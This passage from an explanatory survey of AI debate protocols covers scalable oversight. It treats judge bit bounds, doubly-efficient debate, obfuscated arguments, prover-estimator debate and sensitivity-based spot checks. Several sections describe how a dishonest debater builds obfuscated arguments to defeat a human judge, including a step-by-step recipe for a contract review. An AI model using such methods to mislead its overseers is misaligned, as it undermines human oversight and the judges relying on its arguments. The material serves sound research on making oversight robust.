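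The number of bits the judge reads cannot be reduced much further. The first bit a deterministic judge reads is always in the same position, the second is in one of two positions depending on the first bit's value, the third is in one of four, and so on. Across all possible debates, a judge who reads k bits each time can therefore read fewer than 2ᵏ different positions. If the answer depends on all n input bits, these positions must include all of them, so k must be more than log n. Letting the judge choose positions at random and err up to a third of the time lowers this bound by only three bits.

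Proving even a slightly higher bound would be a major result. If some problem in NP required log n + 6 bits, every circuit for it would need at least 8n gates, but the best lower bound the paper cites for such a problem is about 5n.

The same method compresses any PSPACE debate. After the usual exchange, Alice writes out the judge's calculation gate by gate, and Bob names a faulty gate. The calculation has polynomial size, so the judge reads only O(log n) bits.

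Conversely, a judge who reads O(log n) bits can look in only a polynomial number of places. The players can skip every round the judge would never look at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A table of where the judge looks next also has polynomial size, and it can serve as a hint shared by all questions of the same length. Debates in which the judge reads O(log n) bits therefore decide exactly PSPACE/poly, the class of problems solvable in polynomial space with such a hint.

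The players need unlimited power for the PSPACE result but not for the million-gate circuit, which each of them can evaluate in about a million steps. The paper leaves open how many bits a judge needs in general when the players have limited power. Bits are only a rough measure of human effort, since reading a 20-bit line number takes a moment but deciding whether clause 14 is reasonable may take a lawyer an afternoon.

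### Predicting what people would say

The honest players in doubly-efficient debate must know how people would judge every line. In the protocol for random answers, the proof requires Alice's figures to be within 1/1,200 of the true probabilities when K is 1. If 88 per cent of lawyers would accept a clause and Alice honestly estimates 90 per cent, Bob can challenge that line and will almost certainly win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume too much ability in AI systems, and ask whether approximate knowledge of human judgement would be enough.

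Another difficulty arises when people are predictably wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that these proofs define correctness by human judgement. Suppose nine lawyers in ten misread clause 212 as a permanent cap on prices. If Alice records the right reading, Bob challenges that line and the raters side with him. If she records the misreading, she survives the challenge, but her argument now contains a mistake that may change its conclusion.

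Asking more lawyers does not help, because most of them make the same mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead makes the person the verifier and includes two error rates in its guarantees, one for checks passing false claims and one for the person carrying out checks wrongly. Anyone applying the method has to supply both rates. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, likewise lists good human input as a condition separate from those on the training and the debate itself.

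Nayebi's objection that debate needs an unbiased judge therefore still holds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work with an oracle that is wrong on a limited set of questions. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Nayebi adds that the verification must be exact. This requirement is too strong for the protocol with random answers, and the same paper's comparison of alignment methods describes debate as tolerating noise.

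### Arguments too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate also requires an argument that Alice can write down and that people could in principle check line by line. The contract review considered clauses only singly and in pairs. Including every group of three would add 10.6 million judgements, and there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ groups of ten. A Bob with unlimited computing power could name a harmful group of any size, but a Bob who can only check Alice's record is not guaranteed to find a problem that the review never considered.

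Some computations are short enough to write out, but the written steps don't help people judge the result. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, chooses a move through a long series of multiplications. Alice could record each one, and Bob could check them all. The record would prove that the program chose that move but not show a human player why the move is good.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Nayebi objected that requiring efficient players excludes tasks that an AI can do efficiently but cannot justify in a transcript of polynomial length that people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note the same limitation and ask for a model between the two extremes, in which the honest player always has an efficient strategy but no such transcript has to exist. Allowing the players unlimited computation would remove the restriction on length, but in practice a dishonest player might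 then quickly produce an obfuscated argument that an honest opponent could need exponential time to refute.

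## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find, and prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate does not work when the argument is too long for Alice to write out. For example, if explaining a conclusion to a person takes the square of the number of steps the AI took to reach it, a million-step conclusion takes a trillion steps to explain. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives this as the reason for recursive debate, which works like the halving debate but lets Alice split a claim into simpler sub-claims of any kind.

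Bob's job is then harder because he has to say which sub-claim is false without a full written record to search or unlimited computing power. Alice can split a false claim so that Bob knows one part must be false but has no feasible way to tell which. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument, after finding that dishonest debaters could often construct one in trial debates between people.

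### A false claim about a large number

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that this number, x, is prime.

Bob can show that she is wrong without knowing the factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't produce its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring such numbers is so much harder that the RSA encryption system relies on the difficulty for its security.

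A recursive debate nevertheless requires Bob to locate a factor:

1. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x.
2. Bob picks the interval he disputes.
3. Alice divides that interval into ten and makes the same claim about each part.
4. They continue until one number is left, and the judge checks whether it divides x.

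There are about 10³⁰⁸ candidates, and only one is a factor. If Bob picks at random, the judge almost certainly gets a number that does not divide x, and Alice wins. Bob would have to factor x to win reliably.

Alice can also use Bob's ignorance against him. Suppose he argues that the primality test is reliable by proving a lemma and then showing that the lemma implies the test's reliability. Alice can reply that one of these two steps is wrong, though she can't say which. A judge who samples a few steps from each argument will find only correct ones in Bob's, and almost certainly in Alice's too.

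Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat a real debate. Bob could explain that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring x, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to factor x. They are more worried about obfuscated arguments that look just like honest ones.

### Obfuscated arguments between people

Their trial debates were about physics, with questions about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. They drew several of these arguments as trees of sub-questions. At the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by reading every sub-question.

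The honest arguments were long too. Barnes and Christiano drew two for comparison, and less than half of each tree contained about 30 sub-questions. The debaters' answers at the ends of the branches differed by at most about 100 per cent against 96 per cent. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. If 30 independent steps are each 99 per cent certain, the chance that all are right is about 74 per cent.

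A dishonest debater can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaws are. Applied to the contract, the recipe is:

1. Start with the answer to be defended, that the contract is safe.
2. Find a sub-claim that is probably true if the contract is safe and has about an even chance of being true if it isn't. "Clause 14 is normal in this trade" might do.
3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it supports the answer.
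4. Defend the sub-claim in the same way, and repeat.

If the contract is unsafe and the debater uses ten such sub-claims, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,000, assuming they are independent. The debater can therefore almost certainly build on at least one false sub-claim, and an equally informed opponent may not know which sub-claims are false.

This evidence comes from a small set of physics questions. Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts, according to a reply to a commenter who asked. Barnes and Christiano were less sure how much obfuscation helps in debates without a set structure, because a dishonest debater can already be vague or change the subject.

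Barnes and Christiano nonetheless concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, where someone can write out the whole proof. They had hoped that cross-examination would extend debate to NEXP. The judge can rely on a random search for flaws only when the argument is short enough for the search to find a single flaw, or when its conclusion would be true unless many of its steps were false. They believe that many important decisions fit neither case. An expert may be justifiably 90 per cent confident because of long experience, yet have no argument that a layperson could check step by step.

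### A ladder whose critics must name the flaw

The same trick works against a critique ladder. Suppose the answer is that x is prime, supported by a list of ten intervals that supposedly contain no factors. C1 earns its reward by naming an interval that contains a factor. C2 divides that interval into ten parts and denies that any of them contains a factor, and C3 has to choose among the parts. Like Bob, neither C1 nor C3 can tell which one to choose.

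C1 would end the dispute by naming a factor of x if it had unlimited computing power. Under realistic limits, neither a longer ladder nor more critics on the same side would be enough. A million critics, each testing a billion numbers a second for a century, would test about 3 × 10²⁴ of the 10³⁰⁸ candidates.

The judge also learns almost nothing when the critics fail to find a flaw. If half of all such answers are flawed and a critic would find the flaw only once in a thousand attempts, one failed attempt lowers the probability that the answer is flawed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

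If the designer lets C1 object that one of the ten claims is false without saying which, a dishonest critic could make the same objection to any long, correct answer. The designer therefore needs rules that distinguish justified from unjustified doubt when neither critic can point to a mistake.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice, now called the prover, still splits the claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the sub-claims are to be true instead of having to pick the false one, and Alice has to find fault with his probabilities.

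The rules fix the number of splits, d, and the number of sub-claims in each split, q. They also fix how the answers to a claim's sub-claims determine whether it is true, such as by majority vote. The stability limit ρ, explained below, sets the size of the payments. The debate runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the question. Bob gives p, his probability that the correct answer is yes. A trusted random draw produces a yes with probability p, and Alice receives 1/ρ^(d+1) if it matches her answer.
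2. Alice says whether p is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into q sub-claims, and Bob gives a probability for each combination of answers to them.
4. A random draw selects one combination according to Bob's probabilities. The agreed rule turns it into v, which is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if not. Alice receives v − p times the current stake if she said "too low", p − v times the stake if she said "too high", and nothing if she said "about right".
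5. Alice chooses a sub-claim, and Bob's probability for it becomes the new p. They return to step 2 with a stake ρ times as large.
6. After d splits, Alice again says whether p is too high or too low, and a person judges the remaining sub-claim. The person's verdict takes the place of v.

The stake is 1/ρ^d for the first split and 1 for the human judgement. Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's. In the last step, as in cross-examination, a copy of Alice that has not seen the rest of the debate supplies the material to be judged.

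Step 4 checks whether Bob is consistent. If he gives a claim a 40 per cent chance and then gives its sub-claims probabilities that imply 90 per cent, Alice gains by having said "too low". Step 6 compares his last estimate with human judgement.

### How Bob can doubt everything a little

Suppose Alice again claims that x is prime. Bob has run the primality test, so he sets p to 0. Alice says this is too low and divides the candidate factors into ten intervals. Bob replies that exactly one interval contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely to contain it. Each sub-claim that an interval contains no factor therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being true.

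All ten sub-claims must hold for x to be prime. Every combination that Bob allows contains one false sub-claim, so v is always 0, which agrees with his p, and Alice earns nothing. She then has to choose an interval. If a person judged it next and she said "too low", she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the one time in ten she chose the interval with the factor, so on average she would gain nothing.

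If Alice divides the interval again, Bob spreads the remaining 10 per cent of doubt over the ten parts, 1 per cent to each. In general, Bob's estimate for a true sub-claim is wrong by 1/q after one split and 1/q² after two, so Alice gains very little by pointing to one. To gain more, she would have to know where the factor is.

Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of sub-claims because separate probabilities for each one would contradict his opening estimate that x has no chance of being prime. Ten independent sub-claims that are each 90 per cent likely have a 35 per cent chance of all being true. With q sub-claims there are 2^q combinations, which is 1,024 for ten sub-claims and more than a billion for thirty, so the protocol needs q to stay small.

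Few obfuscated arguments are as symmetrical as this one, so the general proof doesn't assume that even doubt is always the right response. It only requires that Alice can't tell, on average over many questions, whether a set of answers came from Bob's probabilities or from the truth. The proof constructs such a Bob by repeated correction:

1. Bob begins by giving every combination of answers the same probability.
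2. If some simple test that consults Alice can tell his probabilities from the truth by more than a small margin δ, he shifts them in the direction that the test indicates.
3. He adjusts the results so that they are valid probabilities again.
4. He repeats steps 2 and 3 until no such test is left.

This procedure is online gradient descent, and a standard result limits the number of corrections to about a constant times 2^q/δ². In a debate, Bob applies the stored corrections, consulting Alice's strategy as he does so, without ever having to find the factor.

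### How an honest Alice gets paid

Now suppose Alice is right. She claims that clause 14 is normal in the trade, and the agreed rule is that a clause is normal if most of nine comparable contracts contain it. Six of them do. There is one split, and ρ is 3.

If Bob honestly sets p to 100 per cent, Alice receives 1/9, or about 0.11. If he sets it to 40 per cent, her average opening reward falls to 0.04, but he has to account for the missing 60 per cent somewhere.

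After the split, Bob could admit that all six contracts contain the clause. The rule then gives v = 1, and Alice receives (1 − 0.4)/3 = 0.2 for saying that p was too low. Or he could keep to his story and say there is a 60 per cent chance that two of the six, chosen at random, lack the clause. That would give each contract an 80 per cent chance of containing it. Alice picks one, says "too low", and earns 0.2 when a person finds the clause there. Either way, Bob loses about 0.24 to her in total, more than twice what he would have lost by being honest.

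This works because Bob can't cast much doubt on the conclusion without being noticeably wrong about some sub-claim. He could do so if the conclusion depended on 30 sub-claims all being true. He could then say that there is a 60 per cent chance that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which, and he would be wrong by only 0.02 about each. Alice would earn about 0.06 in total, less than the 0.11 she gets when Bob is honest, even though she had told the truth throughout.

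Prover-estimator debate gives little reward for a long argument, whether it is correct or obfuscated. It rejects some correct arguments so that it can reject the obfuscated ones.

### Stability and its corrected definition

The stability condition separates arguments like the one about nine contracts from arguments like the one with 30 essential steps. Let z* be the correct answers to the sub-claims, and let M be the rule that combines them. The split is ρ-stable if, for every probability distribution over answers z,

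P[M(z) ≠ M(z*)] ≤ ρ × max over i of P[zᵢ ≠ z*ᵢ].

In words, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most ρ times the largest chance of being wrong about any one sub-claim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that this is equivalent to a bound on a known measure called fractional block sensitivity.

If the conclusion requires all q sub-claims to be true, and they all are, then ρ is q, because Bob can make the conclusion certainly false while being wrong by only 1/q about each sub-claim. In the clause 14 example, ρ is 3, because overturning the majority requires two of the six supporting contracts to lack the clause, and a random pair includes any given contract a third of the time. Any split whose conclusion can change has a ρ of at least 1.

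The first preprint of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, from June 2025, defined stability incorrectly. The July 2026 version corrects the definition and the main theorem.

The first definition used the probability of each sub-claim given the answers to the sub-claims before it. A split counted as stable if changing all these conditional probabilities by less than ε changed the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε, where ρ was between 0 and 1. In the theorem, ρ was 1/2.

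This definition mishandles mistakes that occur together. Suppose all nine contracts contain the clause, but Bob says there is a 1 per cent chance that none does. His probability for the first contract is wrong by 1 per cent. If the first contract is drawn as containing the clause, which happens 99 per cent of the time, his probabilities for the other eight are exactly right. An honest Alice who checks the probabilities along that draw sees no error larger than 1 per cent, so the first proof bounded the error in the conclusion below half a per cent, when it is actually 1 per cent. She doesn't see Bob's much larger errors, which are in his probabilities for the other eight contracts if the first lacks the clause.

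The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each sub-claim and allows mistakes to be linked in any way. The table applies both definitions to four arguments, with ε set to 0.1. Under the first definition, an argument passes if the chance of a wrong conclusion is below 5 per cent.

| Argument | First definition: highest chance of a wrong conclusion | Stable under the first definition? | Corrected ρ |
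|---|---|---|---|
| All nine sub-claims must hold, and they do | 61% | no | 9 |
| A majority of nine must hold, and six do | 11% | no | 3 |
| A majority of nine must hold, and all nine do | 0.09% | yes | 1.8 |
| Ten steps must hold, each supported by a majority of nine pieces of evidence, and all 90 are sound | 0.9% | yes | 18 |

The last row shows that a chain of ten essential steps remains fragile however well Alice supports each one. Under the first definition, adding more evidence for every step makes such a chain look very safe. Under the corrected definition, Bob can say that one of the ten steps fails, without knowing which, and that five of its nine pieces of evidence are false. He is then wrong by less than 6 per cent about each piece, but the conclusion is certainly false.

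### The main theorem

Theorem 6.1 covers questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that can be checked in T steps with access to an oracle O, which represents human judgement. The paper writes this class as NTIME^O(T) ∩ coNTIME^O(T). If T is polynomial, these are the problems in both NP and coNP relative to O, the same class that a neutral critique ladder handles. The advantage of prover-estimator debate is that nobody has to write out or read the whole proof.

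Let 𝒜 be the set of strategies available to the prover, such as all models of a given size. Let L(x) be the correct answer to question x, A(x) the prover's answer, and V the prover's total payoff. The theorem has two parts.

- Completeness: suppose the argument can be split d times so that every split is ρ-stable, and one strategy in 𝒜 gives the correct answer to x and to every sub-claim that may come up. (The paper calls this second condition 𝒜-provability.) Then some prover in 𝒜 has an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
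- Soundness: for every prover in 𝒜 and every η > 0, some estimator keeps the prover's payoff, averaged over the questions, to at most P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η. The estimator's cost, measured in calls to the prover's strategy, is exponential in q.

The first bound follows from adding up the payments. Let eₖ be the size of Bob's error when k splits remain. Alice always names the direction of the error correctly and then chooses the sub-claim where Bob is most wrong. By stability, the next draw gives a wrong conclusion with probability at most ρ × eₖ₋₁, so her average payment for that split is at least

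(eₖ − ρeₖ₋₁)/ρ^k = eₖ/ρ^k − eₖ₋₁/ρ^(k−1).

The second term of each payoff cancels the first term of the next. She receives e₀ from the human judgement, which cancels the second term of the last payoff and leaves only e_d/ρ^d. The opening payoff averages (1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1). Since ρ is at least 1, their sum is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob's initial error.

For ρ = 3 and five splits, the guaranteed payoff is 1/3⁶, or 1/729. With nine sub-claims in each split, the full tree ends in 59,049 questions for a person. If only one of them exposed a false claim, a Bob who chose his path at random would find it in one debate out of 59,049. The guaranteed payoff is small compared with the final stake of 1, but it is 81 times as large as 1/59,049.

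### Why the prover has to move first

An honest Alice can choose her strategy in advance, because it works against every Bob. But the proof builds Bob's strategy by testing the particular Alice he faces, so he may need a different strategy if Alice changes hers.

Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best response. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader, here Alice, has chosen the strategy that maximizes her payoff given the follower's best response. If she answers a fraction γ of the questions incorrectly, Bob can limit her average payoff to at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η. Answering honestly would give her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) if the conditions for completeness hold, so at equilibrium γ can be at most η × ρ^(d+1).

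In the example with a payoff of 1/729, keeping Alice's error rate to 1 per cent requires an η of 1/72,900. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 1/η², which here is more than five billion, before counting the factor that is exponential in q. As with the protocol for raters who disagree, the theorem describes how the required computation grows, and its constants are too large for planning how much computation to provide.

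*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers this kind of equilibrium much weaker than the one in doubly-efficient debate, where each player's honest strategy works against any opponent. It also reports that training is less stable when it aims for a Stackelberg equilibrium, and criticises the soundness guarantee for holding only on average. With a 1 per cent error rate, Alice could be wrong about every contract of some rare type if such contracts make up no more than 1 per cent of the questions.

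### What happens when an argument is not stable

Only completeness depends on stability. If the correct argument is fragile, an honest Alice may earn less than 1/ρ^(d+1), and training may fail to produce a useful system. Safety does not require stability, because the soundness bound holds for any split Alice proposes, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing from making her argument fragile.

Developers could in principle use Alice's average payoff to check whether training had worked. A payoff close to 1/ρ^(d+1) would mean that nearly all her answers were correct, and a clearly lower one would mean that they shouldn't rely on her. But the soundness bound applies to the best available estimator, so if training produced a poor Bob, Alice could reach the threshold with wrong answers.

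The theorem gives no method for training a good Bob. His corrections depend on knowing the true answers to the training questions, and computing those answers would take exponential time. The proof therefore shows only that an efficient Bob exists. In its list of open problems, written for the first version, the UK AI Security Institute says this exponential search is probably unavoidable in general and asks which natural assumptions would remove it.

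Readers disagreed about how much the result changes. One commenter admired the mathematics but thought it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions, and found the word "avoiding" in the title a little misleading. The reply was that obfuscated arguments should now threaten only completeness, which would be a significant change for most people who knew of the problem. The proof supports this reply for the best possible Bob, but the commenter's doubt still applies when the only correct argument is a long chain of essential steps, as the honest physics arguments sometimes were.

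### Using the protocol on real arguments

Most real arguments contain at least one unstable step. For example, someone has to decide what "comparable" means before counting comparable contracts, and a mistake there could make all the evidence irrelevant. The Institute says the theorems assume everyone knows these steps, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It suspects that accidental mistakes at these steps do less harm than deliberate ones, and asks for a way to make this precise.

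Majority rules are also less reliable when the pieces of evidence are not independent. If all nine comparable contracts came from the same template, six matching clauses would be little more evidence than one. The conclusion might then be wrong even if Bob estimated each contract perfectly and the person judged each one correctly, because the rule for combining them was bad. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* cautions that its protocol does not check independence, so people would have to establish it in some other way. Independence is hardest to establish when the evidence is human opinion, since, as the Institute notes, different judges tend to share the same biases.

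Bob also can't argue back. In an ordinary debate he could point out that clause 212 changes the meaning of clause 14, but in prover-estimator debate he can only lower a probability, and the judge never hears his reason. The Institute would like a protocol that restores counterarguments and cross-examination without bringing back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* reports no experiments, but it recommends features to keep in a test with language models. The prover should both split the claim and choose where to continue, while the estimator should only have to express reasonable uncertainty about where a mistake might lie. The prover should earn a reward in each round for predicting the direction in which the estimator will prove inconsistent. A person or other judge should check the final estimate directly. The training method should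 also suit a game in which the prover leads and the estimator responds. A test that gave the estimator too little time to adapt would therefore not show whether the protocol works.

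## How much debate can gain when human judgement is a black box

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy has to suit the particular Alice he faces. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a protocol with neither weakness. Bob picks a part of the claim at random, using odds he can calculate from the form of the argument, so he doesn't have to find the false part or estimate any probabilities.

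### Drawing a part at random

The players first agree on the number of splits d, the rule that combines the parts of a claim, and a sensitivity limit ρ. The debate then runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into parts and says whether each part is true. She loses if these values don't lead to her claim under the agreed rule.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her values. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
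4. Otherwise, Bob draws one part at random. Alice must defend the value she gave it, and they return to step 2.
5. After d splits, a person judges the remaining part. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

Suppose again that a clause is normal if most of nine comparable contracts contain it, and that Alice says six of them do. If her conclusion that the clause is normal is false, at least two of those six must lack it. Bob then has at least a one in three chance of finding a contract she described wrongly if he picks one of the six at random.

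### Fractional block sensitivity

The same reasoning works for any rule f and any list z of stated values. A sensitive block is a set of parts where reversing Alice's values for exactly those parts changes the conclusion. In the example, each of the 15 pairs among the six contracts is a sensitive block, and every larger sensitive block also contains at least two of the six.

Fractional block sensitivity measures how many sensitive blocks fit side by side when blocks may overlap in fractions. Each block B gets a weight w_B, and the weights of the blocks containing any one part may add up to at most 1:

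fbs_z(f) = max Σ w_B, where w_B ≥ 0 and, for every part i, the blocks containing i have total weight at most 1.

Each of the six contracts belongs to five pairs, so every pair can have a weight of 1/5. The total is 15/5 = 3.

This is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, which approaches the same value from the other side. Here the dual puts weights tᵢ on the parts instead of the blocks:

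fbs_z(f) = min Σ tᵢ, where tᵢ ≥ 0 and the parts in every sensitive block have total weight at least 1.

Giving each of the six contracts a weight of 1/2 and the other three a weight of 0 meets this condition, and the total is again 3. No choice of block weights can exceed any valid total of part weights, because

Σ w_B ≤ Σ_B w_B Σ_{i in B} tᵢ = Σᵢ tᵢ Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ Σ tᵢ.

Both totals are 3, so neither can improve, and the sensitivity is exactly 3. Bob uses the dual to set his odds, drawing part i with probability tᵢ divided by the total.

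| Alice's claim about the nine contracts | Smallest error that would overturn it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Most contain the clause, because six do | two of the six | 3 |
| Most contain the clause, because five do | one of the five | 5 |
| All nine contain it | one of the nine | 9 |
| Not all contain it, because the fourth lacks it | the fourth | 1 |

The odds of checking each part can differ. Suppose the conclusion also requires that the contracts are comparable. This extra part is a sensitive block by itself, so it needs a weight of 1, which raises the total to 4. Bob then checks it one time in four and each of the six contracts one time in eight.

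The stability condition in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* is equivalent to this limit, so the two protocols accept the same arguments.

### The chance of catching a false claim

Suppose Alice's current claim is false.

1. If her values don't lead to her claim, or the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses at once.
2. Otherwise, let B be the set of parts she has described wrongly. Reversing her values for these parts gives the true values, which lead to the opposite conclusion. B is therefore a sensitive block.
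3. The parts in B have a total weight of at least 1, and all the parts together have a total weight of at most ρ. Bob therefore draws a part from B with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. If he does, Alice has to defend another false claim, and the same argument applies to the next split.

The chance that she has already lost or is still defending a false claim after d splits is at least ρ^(−d). If she is still defending one, the person at the end contradicts her.

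With nine parts per split, five splits and a ρ of 3, a false claim loses at least one debate in 3⁵ = 243. If every claim needs all nine of its parts to be true, that minimum falls to one in 9⁵ = 59,049. The tree has the same number of questions at the bottom, so drawing them at random is no better than going through them all.

An honest Alice whose argument stays within the limit never loses, so a single loss shows that she is dishonest or that her argument exceeds the limit. When ρ = 3, running 727 debates catches a false claim with 95 per cent probability, and a person answers one question in each debate.

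This assumes that the person never makes mistakes. If people misjudged one question in a hundred at random, an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least one of the 727 debates. The judge would have to compare loss rates instead, and a dishonest Alice might lose only 1.4 per cent of debates, while an honest one would lose 1 per cent. Telling these rates apart would take thousands of debates. Asking several people each question would make such mistakes rarer.

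### What Bob no longer has to know

The bound of one in 243 applies to each question separately, whatever strategy Alice uses, so Bob doesn't need to study her. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* says that honest play is a dominant strategy for both players. "Dominant" here means that honest play keeps its guarantee against every opponent. If Bob knew which contract lacked the clause, he would do better to choose it than to draw at random.

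Bob does need to solve the linear program. Nine parts have 511 possible blocks, and each extra part roughly doubles that number. For a majority vote, though, he only has to count.

An honest Alice also has little work to do if she can split every claim that comes up and answer all of its parts. In a debate with five splits she states 45 values, and nobody writes out the 59,049 questions. She may contradict herself from one debate to the next, since the proof doesn't require her to be consistent.

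Obfuscated arguments fail the sensitivity check. The claim that x is prime because none of ten intervals contains a factor has a sensitivity of 10. With a limit of 3, Alice loses immediately, even if x is prime. Raising the limit to 10 would let her make the argument, but Bob's chance of reaching a factor, if there is one, would then be about 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

### A limit on any checker

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that, under certain assumptions, no protocol can work with far fewer than 243 questions. The proof treats an honest Bob and the judge as one checker that can see the whole tree and talk to Alice as much as it likes. The checker can learn how people would answer the questions at the bottom only by asking.

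Suppose Alice's claim is true, and six of the nine parts are true whenever a true claim is split.

1. Pick two of the six true parts at random. Pick two of the six true parts of each of those, and continue to the bottom of the tree. This selects 2⁵ = 32 questions.
2. Reverse the human verdicts on these 32 questions. The part above each pair of reversals changes in turn, as does every selected part further up, so the original claim is now false.
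3. Let Alice behave exactly as she did when the claim was true. The checker sees no difference until it asks one of the 32 questions.
4. Any particular question has at most one chance in 243 of being among the 32. If the checker asks m questions, its chance of noticing the change is therefore at most m/243 for at least one choice of the 32.

Asking m questions changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. For 95 per cent reliability, ρ = 3 and five splits, the minimum is 219 questions, and the protocol uses 727.

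The proof makes three assumptions, and each leaves a way around the limit:

- **The questions at the bottom are all different.** If nine parts all rest on the same question, one answer settles them all, even if the rule requires every part to be true. Human verdicts on different questions can also be closely related, whereas the proof reverses any 32 of them and leaves the rest alone.
- **The tree is fixed.** The introduction describes the result as a limit for any question whose best decomposition has sensitivity ρ at each step, but the theorem concerns one given tree. It doesn't rule out a sturdier argument for the same claim.
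- **Human judgement is a black box.** A checker that knew something about how people reach their verdicts might be able to infer some of them without asking.

The limit applies to Bob's questions and the judge's together, including those Bob answers with his own model of human judgement, so it is not a limit on human effort. The protocol in which Bob names one wrong line still needs only one human judgement on this tree, but Bob may have to work through all 59,049 questions first.

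### Whether the judge could do Bob's job

Bob only has to solve a linear program and make a random draw. A computer program could do both without any information about contracts, and it would still provably catch a false claim at least once in 243 debates, because the proof depends only on Bob's odds. A judge with such a program could therefore question Alice alone. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* keeps Bob as a debater, so this is an inference from its proof. Chiesa and colleagues support the inference with a more general result, that any debate with an efficient honest opponent can be turned into a single-adviser protocol with the same guarantees.

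The same applies to a critique ladder. If C1 can do no better than pick a part at random, the designer could replace it with a program.

Again by inference, a second player who can predict human verdicts could still save most of the human effort. The 727 debates could run without a person, and Bob would predict the final verdict in each and choose one where he expects a person to disagree with Alice. The person would then answer one question instead of 727. But if Bob is dishonest or predicts badly, he might choose a debate in which Alice's last value is true, and her false claim would survive. Although the program needs 727 human judgements, it doesn't need a second AI that the judge can trust.

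Bob's knowledge matters most when an argument is fragile. One example is the parity question about a contract with 300 optional clauses, where each step splits a claim in half. An error in either half changes the result, so the sensitivity is 2 at every split and ρ^d is 2³⁰⁰, which makes random draws useless. An optimal Bob can settle the question because he already knows all 2³⁰⁰ verdicts, but the lower bound counts every verdict he looks up. If Bob can consult only a feasible number of verdicts, debate loses its advantage over a single adviser on this question.

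### Spot-checking a single adviser

Chen and colleagues start from a single adviser and reach a similar kind of check for computations they call ε-robust, meaning that they can withstand a fraction ε of wrong answers. If later questions depend on earlier answers, only the answers that somebody changed directly count towards this fraction.

Their most economical protocol for robust computations uses cryptography:

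1. Alice carries out the whole procedure and records every question and answer. She sends the judge a short digital fingerprint of the record, so that she can't change an entry later.
2. She proves, by a standard method, that the recorded answers lead to her conclusion.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, and Alice reveals them with evidence that they match the fingerprint.
4. The judge puts those questions to the oracle and rejects the conclusion if any answer differs.

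If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the entries must be wrong. The chance that the judge picks none of the wrong entries is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14 per cent, and further checks reduce it.

The fingerprint is secure only against an Alice with limited computing power. The steps that generate later questions may be fragile even if the final result is robust, so many slightly different records might be possible. An Alice with unlimited computing power could choose among them after learning which entries the judge wants to see. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making her send a checksum of each layer of questions at the start, which leaves at most one nearby record that matches the checksums.

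*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes robustness as the special case in which every answer has the same weight. Uneven weights can make wrong answers much easier to find. In the tree with ρ = 3 and five splits, overturning the conclusion takes at least 32 wrong answers out of 59,049. Drawing answers with equal odds turns up one of those 32 about once in 1,845 attempts, while drawing them with Bob's odds turns one up about once in 243.

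| Way of catching a false claim at least 95 per cent of the time | Verdicts looked up by the judge and Bob | Human judgements | Relies on an honest Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person answers every question | 59,049 | 59,049 | no |
| The judge spot-checks a full record evenly | about 5,500 | about 5,500 | no |
| A program draws parts using Bob's odds | 727 | 727 | no |
| Bob predicts the last verdict in each of 727 debates | about 727 | 1 | yes |
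| Bob reviews the whole tree and names an error | up to 59,049 | 1 | yes |

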